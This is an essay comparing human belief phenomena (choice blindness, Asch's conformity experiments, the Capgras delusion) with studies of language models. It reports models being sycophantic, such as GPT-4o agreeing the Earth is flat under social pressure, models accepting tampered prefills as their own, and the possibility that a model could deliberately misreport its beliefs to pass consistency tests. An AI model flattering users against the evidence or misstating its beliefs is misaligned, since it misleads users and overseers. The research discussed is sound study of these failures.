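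The best evidence that people form new beliefs comes from *Self-delivered misinformation*, in which 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers secretly altered some answers, discussed them with the participants, and then gave out a second questionnaire. When people had accepted an altered answer, their later answer moved towards it 68% of the time. Only 19% of the unaltered answers changed at all. The questions were about facts, so taste and indifference are less likely explanations. But some participants may have been repeating what they thought they had said before.

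Results in politics are mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers during a Swedish election campaign to place the respondents in the opposing political camp. Participants noticed at most 22% of the alterations, and defending the false answers changed how some of them intended to vote. The Argentine study found no such change. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least temporarily.

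No single explanation fits all these results. The witnesses seem to have acquired beliefs, while many of the people who rated faces may have had only a slight preference to begin with.

### Telling a model that it said something else

Wu also tested 15 language models. Each chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The user then calmly replied as if the model had preferred the other response, and asked what made it stronger. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33% of cases.

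The model's real choice was still in the conversation, so it only had to reread it. Some models seem to have relied on their written reasons to do this. When they had given only a letter, "A" or "B", four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 52%. Six models almost never accepted it either way. (A user who argues for the other response is applying social pressure, which is a different test.)

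Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the model's own words instead. They first asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They put each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept the 652 that it answered the same way every time. Coin tosses would produce that result for only about 24 questions, so weak preferences are a less likely explanation here. The researchers then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether anyone had tampered with it. The model said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never reported tampering when the text was its own. It often returned to its usual preference without saying that someone else had written the inserted text.

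In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey (2026) examined what Claude models rely on when they judge whether they meant to say something. In one experiment, Lindsey asked the models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

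Lindsey then added the internal pattern associated with bread to the model's activity while it read the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the bread pattern after the reply, did not have this effect. So the model's answer about whether the word was its own depended partly on its earlier activity. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

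G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, but they wrote the first words of its reply themselves: "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually answered that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced the activity stored for the question with activity from a question about haggis. The text was the same, but the model now accepted the opening as its own. In four of the five topics they tried, the probability of the model answering "prefilled" fell from over 50% to under 1%.

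### What there is to remember

The people in the face experiment had a memory of choosing as well as the photograph in their hand. A model's record of what it said is mostly the text of the conversation, so these experiments are less similar than they seem.

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | What was left to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, people | The photograph handed over | Memory of choosing, and the preference itself |
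| Wu, models | The user's account of the choice | The model's own words, still in the conversation |
| Wang and colleagues, models | The model's own words | The preference itself, and activity from reading the question |
| Lindsey, models | One word of the reply | Activity from reading the sentence |

Wu's models still had evidence of their original choice, like a person whose chosen photograph is still on the table, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested had the altered text as their main record of what they had answered.

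A model's activity while reading a question indicates what it was likely to say, but does not record what it did say. Suppose a model would answer "indie" 60% of the time and "blockbusters" 40% of the time. The computer picks one of these at random and adds it to the text, which is the only record of the choice. If a researcher inserts "blockbusters", the model is in exactly the state it would have been in if the computer had picked that word, so no amount of introspection could reveal the difference. A longer insertion is easier to detect, because its style may not match the model's.

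*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows the same thing for secret choices. Models told to secretly choose one of ten options had no choice stored, and their later answers were spread over all ten. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the text, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. This supports the suspicion that models playing twenty questions had often never picked anything.

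*From change blindness to choice blindness* reports that people often later remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. Something comparable can happen to a model within a conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see if told that the answer was its own, but not if told that another model had given it. An answer the model never gave could therefore influence what it says next if the answer were labeled as its own. Unlike the effect on the kidnapping witnesses, this influence would normally end with the conversation.

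### Must a believer know what it believes?

A believer need not also believe that it has each of its beliefs. If this were required, the belief about the belief would need a further belief about it, and so on without end. The requirement would also exclude a dog that waits at the door because it expects someone home, if the dog has no views about its own mind.

A milder requirement is that believers can usually say what they believe when asked. Most adults can, and they rarely need to examine themselves to do it. When asked whether they believe Ottawa is the capital of Canada, they think about Canada. The people in the choice blindness experiments could also say what they believed. They were wrong about which answer they had given earlier, but a person can make that mistake and still know what they think now.

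Choice blindness therefore supports the parity argument less than one might expect. Any participants who had no opinion had no belief to recognise, and any who formed a new one could report it correctly. Only people who kept their original opinion but could not recognise it would be counterexamples to the milder requirement, and some who seemed to fit this description had noticed the switch but not mentioned it. Animals and small children are a better reason to reject a requirement of self-knowledge.

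Requiring believers to recognise their own past answers would exclude people with severe amnesia, and many other adults during a choice-blindness experiment. It would also count against a model for failing to detect an insertion that left no trace. Failing to recognise a past answer doesn't show whether a person or model takes the claim itself to be true.

A more useful test would insert a false answer on a subject the model reliably gets right. A researcher could edit the conversation so that the model appears to have named Sydney as the capital of Australia, then ask for the capital again. A model that answers "Canberra" has kept its belief, even if it doesn't detect that someone else wrote "Sydney". Claude Opus 4.5 often kept its preferences in the same way. If the model defends Sydney instead, the researcher should ask again in a new conversation without the inserted answer.

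## Asch's line experiment: giving up a judgment under social pressure

In the choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly changed people's answers. The psychologist Solomon Asch instead had everyone else in the room disagree with the participant. Many participants did badly by the standard that a believer should hold on to a plain fact when other people deny it.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes showing seven to nine male students in a classroom two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. The students took turns saying aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. The task was easy, because the wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. But all except one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real participant heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

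The 123 real participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of these rounds, while people who judged the same lines without a group were wrong less than 1% of the time. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that 29 of the 123 never yielded, 35 yielded at least eight times, and six yielded every time. Most people settled early on whether to yield, and over half of those who ever yielded had done so by the second false round. A few people agreed with the group even when the lines differed by seven inches.

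Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. If that person went over to the majority after six rounds, errors jumped to roughly their usual level. They rose less if he left, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. The error rate also fell, to 9%, when one person disagreed with the group by choosing a line even further off than theirs.

### Saying it and believing it

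Asch interviewed each participant immediately afterwards. Some who had yielded had decided that the group was right and they were wrong. Others had gone along to avoid spoiling the results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in their eyesight. Several had tried to see the lines as the group apparently did, mostly without success. A very few insisted, apparently sincerely, that all the answers they gave had looked right to them.

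Other participants hardly ever yielded, even though they thought the group was probably right. They said they had a duty to report what they saw. Anyone who inferred beliefs from the answers alone would have misjudged these participants, as well as those who went along with the group while thinking it was wrong.

The interviews have their own weaknesses. When Asch asked 58 people how often they had answered against their own first choice, they underestimated by four on average, probably because they were embarrassed. He also showed the lines again to people who had yielded often, and they judged them correctly. But he had already told them about the trick, so this shows that they could see the difference, not that they had believed what they saw during the experiment.

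Letting people answer in private is another way to separate belief from politeness. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard distinguish conforming to other people's expectations from accepting their answers as evidence. They had some students answer aloud in front of three accomplices, as in Asch's experiment, and others answer by pressing a button behind a partition. Each student faced 12 rounds of false answers from the group with the lines in view and 12 more when judging from memory.

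| | Errors with the lines in view (out of 12) | Errors from memory (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering aloud | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Pressing a button | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Privacy reduced the errors, but most remained. One reason may be that some students had not realised that nobody could identify their answers. Other results suggest that students behind the partitions still felt pressure to fit in. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors, students pressing buttons made about twice as many errors as those offered no prize. Nearly half of the students offered the prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Errors fell most when students wrote down their own answer before learning the others'. Those answering aloud then made fewer than three errors in all 24 rounds, instead of about seven.

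### Does it still happen?

Asch's result has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that a 1996 meta-analysis of 44 close replications, by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, found an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader ran their own version with 202 students in Bern, each facing five accomplices, and found an error rate of 33%. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2019 replication in Bosnia in which 59% of participants yielded at least once, compared with 76% in Asch's experiment.

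Half of the Bern students received a Swiss franc for each right answer, and their error rate was 25%. A prize larger than a franc might have had more effect. But money doesn't always make people more independent. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen earlier. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. We would expect this if people wanted to be right, because other people's answers are more useful to someone who didn't get a good look.

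Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, and the share of students who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes than when it had said no. For example, 72% said trade unions should have more power after the group said yes, compared with 29% after it said no. The questions were very general and the students may rarely have thought about them, so many students may have had no settled opinion to give up.

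### What two dissenting witnesses are worth

Yielding can be reasonable, because other people's answers are evidence. Suppose options A and B are equally likely at the start, everyone who looks is right 99 times in 100, and each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Someone who looks and sees A should give odds of 99 to 1 that A is right. If another person says B, that is equally strong evidence for B, so the odds become even. If a second person says B, the odds become 99 to 1 against A, and anyone who cares only about being right should switch.

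This changes if the judges are not independent. If the second person always copies the first, their answer adds no evidence and the odds stay even. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second person is copying. After the first person has said B, the probability that the second will also say B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 if B is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 if A is right. The first probability is about twice the second, so the odds against A are only about 2 to 1. Many of Asch's participants suspected that the others were following the first speaker, but some yielded anyway.

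A whole group can also give the wrong answer without anyone copying, for instance if they have all misunderstood the instructions or are all in on a trick. The table lists the odds that result from assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, beside Asch's error rates for groups of different sizes.

| People who disagree | Odds against one's own view, all judges independent | The same odds with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake | Error rate in Asch's experiment |
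|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | About even | 3.6% |
| 2 | 99 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 9,801 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 970,299 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 35.1% |
| 15 | About 9 × 10²⁷ to 1 | 9 to 1 | 31.2% |

If there is even a small chance that the others all share a mistake, extra people soon stop adding evidence. Asch's error rates also levelled off after three or four opponents. This doesn't prove that his participants were weighing evidence, since embarrassment might level off too. They also yielded much less often than would be justified by the calculation. The cards stayed in front of them, so they could keep checking and may have been far more than 99% sure of what they saw.

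It is harder to explain by evidence alone why an ally whose answer was even worse than the majority's helped so much, because he did not support the right line. His answer did show that the others were not all copying one another and that people in the room could be badly wrong. But it also meant that the participant was no longer the only one to stand out, which may have mattered more.

Asch's results therefore support the parity argument against one test, which requires a believer to keep asserting a claim when others deny it. Participants who yielded out of embarrassment often still believed what they saw. Those who decided that the group was right had held a belief and then given it up, possibly for a good reason.

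### Models that agree too readily

The social pressure on a language model usually comes from its user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found sycophancy across models trained on people's ratings, probably because the raters had preferred answers they agreed with. In 2025 researchers built tests of how well models keep to their answers over several rounds of disagreement. By then developers were trying to reduce sycophancy through training. OpenAI reports doing so for GPT-5, and Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. Anthropic later trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on artificial conversations in which users push back.

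Models can also face a group that disagrees with them, such as the misleading agents in Xu and colleagues' study. How much a model should trust the group depends on who is in it. Ten copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people.

### Five basic facts

Sokol and colleagues wanted to find out whether models have core beliefs, meaning beliefs that so much else depends on that giving them up would force changes in many others. They chose five false statements that contradict well-established facts:

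- The Earth is flat.
- The Apollo Moon landing was fake.
- Barcelona is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is false.
- 2 + 2 = 5.

They regard the arithmetic as the most fundamental of the five subjects and Spain's capital as the least.

Each conversation started with one of these statements, which the model rejected. The researchers then tried to change its mind over up to 20 turns, using four kinds of pressure. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text cannot really know anything, held the model to its earlier concessions, and criticised how it argued rather than what it said. They gave no evidence about the Earth, Spain or anything else in dispute.

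The eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, all gave way to appeals to friendship and trust, typically after three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described how horizons and daylight would work there. The eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were harder to persuade. Some explained what was wrong with the user's demands and kept to the facts even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But Sokol and colleagues eventually got every model to give way, generally by combining arguments for scepticism with criticism of how the model was arguing.

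Sokol and colleagues scored the models severely, failing a model on a fact if it gave way in any of five conversations. They do not report how often each model gave way. A model with a 10% chance of giving way in each conversation, independently of the others, would have a 41% chance of failing. Under the same rule, 94 of Asch's 123 participants would fail, because they yielded at least once.

Sokol and colleagues also counted suspending judgment as giving way, although it is very different from accepting the false claim. If a model could not trust anything it learned in training, it would have as much reason to doubt that the Earth is flat as to doubt that it is round. The argument could therefore justify suspending judgment at most, and philosophy students sometimes do that in seminars without changing what they believe in everyday life.

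Some models did assert the false claim, but it is unclear whether they were only playing along. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as a supposition and did not count openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been pretending without saying so. The models also rejected the false claim again at the start of each new conversation, so any change in one conversation did not carry over to the next.

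### Would people have held out?

According to Sokol and colleagues, people protect their core beliefs even when they cannot answer an argument against them, whereas models keep theirs only as long as they can answer. The claim about people comes from theory and earlier research on belief. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that inquiry depends on some certainties, such as "I have hands", which are not open to ordinary doubt. W. V. Quine described beliefs as a web, in which changing a central one means adjusting many others. Psychologists have found that people often invent excuses to protect beliefs that matter to their identity.

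All this makes the contrast plausible, but Sokol and colleagues did not test people in these conversations and say they have not established a difference. They predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while conceding that they could not answer the argument. In support, they note that no model did this at the point where it gave way. But this is true by their definition, because a model that kept the belief would not have counted as giving way. To test the prediction, they would need to report how often models conceded the argument and kept the belief at any point in the conversations.

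Asch's experiment is some evidence that people might not pass these tests, since his participants contradicted what they could see without hearing any argument. But the length of a line probably mattered little to them, and most of them might well have refused to say that 2 + 2 = 5. People would probably do better than GPT-4o on the five facts. It is harder to guess how they would compare with the newer models, especially if an experimenter could try five times and count only the worst result.

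### Evidence or flattery?

A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may be flattering the user or learning from them. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to distinguish the two. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. From those answers they calculate how likely the model should think the outcome is once it has the evidence, and compare this with the probability it actually gives.

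Here is an example with invented figures. A model gives two negotiators a 40% chance of reaching a deal. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller will lower the price early on if they are going to reach a deal, and a 30% chance if they are not. Once the seller has lowered the price, the probability of a deal should be

(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 57%.

Atwell and colleagues then ask for the model's probability in three ways: with no opinion given, with an unnamed person predicting a deal, and with the user predicting one. Suppose the answers are 57%, 62% and 75%. The rise from 57% to 62% could be a reasonable response to an extra opinion. The further 13 points appear only because the opinion is the user's, and Atwell and colleagues treat them as sycophancy.

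They tried the method on predictions of how conversations would end and on judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable. The models shifted towards the user's view. This usually took answers further from Bayes' rule in models that already overreacted to evidence, but could bring them closer by accident in models that underreacted. Further training that rewarded models for matching their own Bayesian calculations reduced both the sycophancy and the errors.

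This method works for moral questions as well as factual ones, because nobody needs to know the right answer. But it assumes that the user's opinion is worth no more than a stranger's. A user taking part in a negotiation probably knows more about the deal than an unnamed person, so a model may be right to give the user's prediction more weight. The method could also miss some sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a model that hears only one outside opinion may guess that the user shares it.

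One could avoid the first problem by asking the model to rate each person's reliability and calculating how far its view should shift. A simpler check is to repeat the same objection. A user who makes it four times is still one witness, so a model might reasonably shift after the first objection but has no new reason to shift after the fourth. The models in the core-beliefs study that gave way after several turns of pressure received no evidence about the disputed fact in any of those turns.

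People could take a test like this too. Atwell and colleagues cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which models' updates strayed further from Bayes' rule than people's did, but that study did not involve social pressure. To add social pressure, researchers could ask people and models the same questions, then show them the answers of one, two or three others. The researchers would say how reliable those others were and whether they had conferred. Participants would answer again in front of the group, and once more in private. People who then went back to their original answers had probably not changed their minds. A model could give its private answer in a new conversation, but an empty one would remove the evidence along with the pressure. The researchers would therefore have to include the others' answers as neutral information from people who would never see the reply.

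## The Capgras delusion: convictions that resist evidence and may not guide action

People with delusions hold on to a false judgment even when everyone they know disagrees, unlike the many participants in Asch's experiments who gave up a correct one because a few strangers disagreed. In the Capgras delusion, someone is convinced that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced another person, usually a partner or relative. The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and a colleague described the first case, a woman known as Madame M. She believed that impostors had replaced her family, the residents of Paris and the "whole world" (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019, *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*).

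Some patients still eat, sleep and live with the person they call an impostor, as in a well-known case described by Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*. It is hard to tell whether such patients believe what they say.

### A familiar face that feels like a stranger's

Most people's skin conducts electricity slightly better when they see a familiar face, which is a sign of an emotional response. Some people with brain damage can't tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but their skin still responds more to the familiar ones. This suggests that the brain recognises faces in two ways, one conscious and one emotional. The psychologists Ellis and Young predicted that people with the Capgras delusion would show the reverse, recognising faces consciously but without the usual emotional response, and later experiments confirmed this.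 A man whose wife looks the same as ever but feels like a stranger might conclude that she is someone else.

The missing response can't be the whole cause, because people with damage to a particular area at the front of the brain also lack this response but don't develop the delusion (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015, *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*). Many researchers therefore look for a second factor, but they disagree about what it is.

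Max Coltheart and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to adopt the impostor explanation at first, because it explains the strange feeling so well, and that the fault lies in keeping it as evidence against it builds up. Ryan McKay replies that adopting it would be reasonable only if an impostor had been fairly probable beforehand. If, to use invented figures, the odds of an impostor were one to a million, and the strange feeling were 1,000 times more likely with an impostor than with one's real wife, the odds given the feeling would still be only one to a thousand. McKay suggests that the second factor is a tendency to favour whatever explanation best fits the experience, however improbable it was beforehand.

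Neither version explains every patient's delusion. Currell and colleagues found 34 people with the delusion in the records of a London mental health service. One said that impostors had replaced the police, and another said they had replaced the population of Great Britain. A missing response to familiar faces can't explain a belief about people the patient has never met.

### What makes delusions unlike ordinary beliefs

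Delusions resist evidence. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a young woman who said she was dead. She accepted that dead people do not usually move or talk, and that she was doing both, but she did not change her mind. Another woman was convinced that a man loved her and meant to propose. He told her on the phone that he did not love her and could barely remember who she was, but she remained convinced.

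These delusions also conflict with other things the patient accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes a woman who said in a single interview both that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton also contradicted one another, but he changed them as soon as he considered them together.

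Delusions may not lead to the actions one would expect. People with the Capgras delusion can worry about a missing relative but make little effort to find them, and can be friendly, or even flirtatious, with the supposed impostor. In a classic example of a different delusion, a man accused the hospital's nurses of trying to poison him but ate the food they brought.

### How often do people act on their delusions?

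Such stories led many psychiatrists to think that patients rarely act on their delusions, but there was little data. For *Acting on delusions. I* (1993), Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues interviewed 83 people with delusions soon after their admission to London hospitals, and asked each what they had done because of their most important delusion. In the detailed results, 60% reported at least one action and 20% reported three or more, although the abstract says that half reported at least one. Avoiding things counted as acting. For example, 36% had stopped meeting friends.

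The researchers also interviewed relatives and others who knew 59 of the patients. A panel of clinicians then judged whether the behaviour these people described fitted the patient's delusions. About half of the patients had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion in the month before admission, and 77% had acted on at least one delusion.

The two kinds of report disagreed about which patients had acted. A 22-year-old woman who thought people were using occult powers to harm her said she had done nothing about it. Her parents said she had assaulted them, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about their diabolic powers. Another woman, who thought her neighbours were impostors, said she had asked them who they really were and had looked for a home elsewhere, but her sister had noticed neither. An observer can also see an action without recognising the reason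 for it. One patient wore a green tie because he thought the IRA was watching him and the tie would protect him.

Later studies give similar figures. *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia* reports that 51 of 77 patients (66%) had acted on their delusions, and *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* reports 61%. Wessely's figures may be too high for people with delusions in general, because acting on a delusion is one reason people are admitted to hospital. But they show that inaction is not a general feature of delusions.

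There is less evidence about the Capgras delusion in particular. Of Currell's 34 patients, 14 thought the impostor meant harm, six had been verbally hostile to them, and none had been physically violent, according to their records. The study covered aggression but not searches, so the claim that these patients seldom search for the missing person rests largely on individual cases.

### If delusions are not beliefs, what are they?

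The psychiatrist Berrios called delusions "empty speech acts", meaning that the patient's words express nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that patients act on their delusions. Some people who say they are dead have stopped eating and washing, and a man who believed he had a second head tried to shoot it off. Patients also defend their delusions when challenged, which would be odd if their words had no meaning.

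Gregory Currie and his collaborators make a more plausible proposal, which Wilkinson (2014) explains: delusions are imaginings, not beliefs, and patients mistake them for beliefs. This would explain why a patient can have a delusion without evidence, despite knowing things that conflict with it, and without acting on it. Someone can imagine a murder in the library without any evidence of one, while remembering that the library is empty, and without calling the police.

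But people can usually stop imagining something when they want to, and they rarely move house because of something they imagine. Currie's proposal also requires the patient to mistake imagining that their wife is an impostor for believing it. That mistake is itself a false belief, and it would have to survive years of contrary evidence, such as never having looked for their real wife. The proposal therefore replaces one stubborn false belief with another. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, is sympathetic to the view that some delusions are not beliefs, but concludes that explaining them with familiar states such as imagination raises puzzles as hard as the original one.

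Andy Egan suggests that delusions are a mixture of belief and imagination, which he calls "bimagination". Noordhof objects that it is unclear what such a state would explain. If a man who "bimagines" that his wife is missing may or may not look for her, the term fits whatever he does but doesn't help us predict it.

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, describes delusions without introducing a new kind of state. On his dispositionalist view, someone can have only some of the dispositions typical of a belief, and then it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. He compares this to asking whether a man who is five foot eleven is tall, where the best answer may be to give his height. Similarly, one can say that a patient sincerely calls his wife an impostor and sleeps beside her every night, without adding that he does or doesn't believe she is one.

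In *Delusions as Doxastic States*, Tim Bayne discusses Marga Reimer's suggestion that delusions are anomalous beliefs in the way that penguins are anomalous birds. The analogy is limited because a penguin is a bair by ancestry, whatever it can or can't do, while a state that does nothing a belief does is not a belief. Schwitzgebel's imaginary Daiyu is an example. She supposedly believes that most pearls are white, but she says that most are black and would never suggest pearls to a friend who wants white jewellery. The main effect of her "belief" is that she says "seventeen" when asked to pick a number. A delusion therefore has to do a fair amount of what beliefs do before it counts as one.

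Sincere speech might be enough for people to say that someone believes something. Rose and colleagues told people in 22 countries about Don, who says after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat or sleep with her, and in the other he carries on as before. Among the 5,554 people who understood the story, 91% said that Don believed his claim in the first version, and 80% said so in the second. Rose and colleagues conclude that people go by what someone sincerely says and largely disregard their other behavior. But the study offered only two answers, "believes" and "does not believe", and some people might have chosen "partly" if they could. Bishop's survey about an invented law showed how much a missing option can matter. The study also shows only how people use the word "believes", which may not settle what belief is.

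### The parity argument, applied to patients

In a 2010 book, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defends the view that delusions are beliefs. The main argument on the other side, as she and Miyazono set it out, is that beliefs respond to evidence, delusions do not, and so delusions are not beliefs. There is a matching argument about guiding action. Her reply to both has the form of the parity argument:

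1. Superstitions and prejudices are beliefs.
2. They often resist evidence, and people don't always act on them.
3. Therefore a belief need not always respond to evidence or guide action.

The standard for delusions here is how ordinary believers behave, just as the standard for models is how people behave. As with models, the argument only removes an objection, in this case to counting delusions as beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono's positive reason for counting them is that attributing delusions helps us predict and understand what people do, as attributing other beliefs does.

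Tumulty (2012) rejects the first premise. If delusions resemble some of our most irrational attitudes, perhaps neither the delusions nor those attitudes are beliefs. This is plausible for some superstitions, since a person who touches wood may not think that it does anything, but much less plausible for a prejudice that determines whom an employer hires. Bortolotti and Miyazono object that we would have far fewer beliefs by such a strict standard.

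Schwitzgebel accepts that ordinary beliefs can be irrational in the same ways as delusions, but he thinks the degree matters. Someone can depart from the usual pattern of a belief in a few ways and still hold it, but with enough departures it is no longer clear whether they believe it. This resembles the reply that tests of coherence were always a matter of degree, and it has the same drawback, since someone has to say how many departures are too many.

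Noordhof defends a requirement that believers be *able* to respond to evidence, even if they don't always do so. Carolina Flores had argued that people with delusions meet this requirement. She noted that they avoid unwelcome evidence or try to explain it away, which suggests they recognize that it counts against the delusion, and that some give up their delusions in therapy. Noordhof compares people with delusions to a runner whose injury always forces them to stop before two miles. The runner cannot currently run two miles, even if they could without the injury. Likewise, if something always prevents a patient from responding to evidence against a delusion, the patient lacks the ability to do so. On this view, therapy may give the patient that ability rather than reveal one they already had.

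But another of Noordhof's own examples makes the requirement look too strict. Noordhof concludes that a parent may be unable to respond rationally to strong evidence that their son committed a terrible crime, yet still says, as almost anyone would, that the parent believes the son is innocent. If that is right, a person can believe a particular claim without being able to weigh the evidence against it.

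The parent is therefore more useful to the parity argument than the Capgras patient, because it is disputed whether the patient believes his wife is an impostor.

### What a model reports and what it decides

A language model can also say one thing and do another. It might put the chance of heart disease at 30% and then make a diagnosis that this estimate doesn't explain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for such gaps, partly to put Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement into practice. A 2025 study by Pal and colleagues had checked whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues wanted a stricter test that assumed nothing about the model's goals.

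They used 200 cases for each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and babies and children with a fever or persistent crying. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

Their main test is whether the reported probability contains all the information about the patient's condition that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, and diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy.

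| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed as ill | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Diagnosed as healthy | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All patients given 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reported probability is accurate on average, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the model's decisions separate a sicker group from a healthier one, which the reported probability does not do. The model must have used information in its decisions that it left out of its report. Otherwise, the share of ill patients would have been about the same in both groups.

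Yamin and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at low and high reasoning levels. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the probability alone, then added the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others, averaged over the four tasks. The reduction was largest for heart disease. These models are all more than a year old. The result fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the best models' stated probabilities capture most, but not all, of the information in their other answers.

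A second test checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were borderline, and Llama failed on the fever cases.

A model can fail the first test without having a hidden opinion. Suppose its credence was 45% for the first group in the table and 20% for the second, but its reports were noisy and it happened to report 30% for all these patients. Its decisions would still contain information that its reports lacked. As in the accounts of noisy probability judgments and survey answers, averaging many reports for each patient would show how much of the gap was noise. Training could also distort a model's reports more than its decisions.

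Passing the tests would not prove much either. A system that chose its numbers and decisions at random would pass the first test, because its decisions would contain no information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated enough model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Missing belief or competing motives?

The use requirement says that a belief should help determine what someone says or does. If stating the belief is enough, the Capgras patient passes, since he tells people about the impostor. A model would also pass by repeating a probability that affected none of its decisions. The requirement is informative only if the belief must affect behaviour other than stating it.

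On that stricter reading, the patient who carries on as before resembles an extreme case of the models' failure. He may be equally certain that his keys are in the hall and that his wife is an impostor, but he acts only on the first. His behavior is a better guide to which statement is true than how sure he says he is. Perhaps he has one set of beliefs that guides his conversation and another that guides the rest of his life.

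For the models, the same result is stronger evidence that the stated number was inaccurate than that the model had no belief. Information about the patient's illness clearly affected the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement applies to inner representations, and one of these could have guided the diagnosis even if the stated number described it badly.

The patient may also have reasons not to act. Suppose he is 80% sure that the woman is an impostor, but thinks that accusing his real wife would be nine times as bad as living with an impostor. He should accuse her only if he is more than 90% sure, so it makes sense for him to say nothing. This doesn't explain why a patient who is completely certain would fail to act, but he might fear going back to hospital or have nowhere else to live. Bortolotti and Miyazono add that schizophrenia often reduces motivation, so a patient may intend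 to act but never do it.

A clinician can test these explanations. If low motivation explains why a patient doesn't act on the delusion, he should also fail to act on ordinary beliefs, for example by not going to the shop when he knows there is no food. If he fails to act only on the delusion, low motivation is a poor explanation. The clinician could also look at actions that take almost no effort. Someone who thinks a stranger has taken his wife's place might stop confiding in her, or quietly ask her something that only his wife would know. If he does nothing like this, and has no particular reason not to, it is harder to say that he believes she is a stranger.

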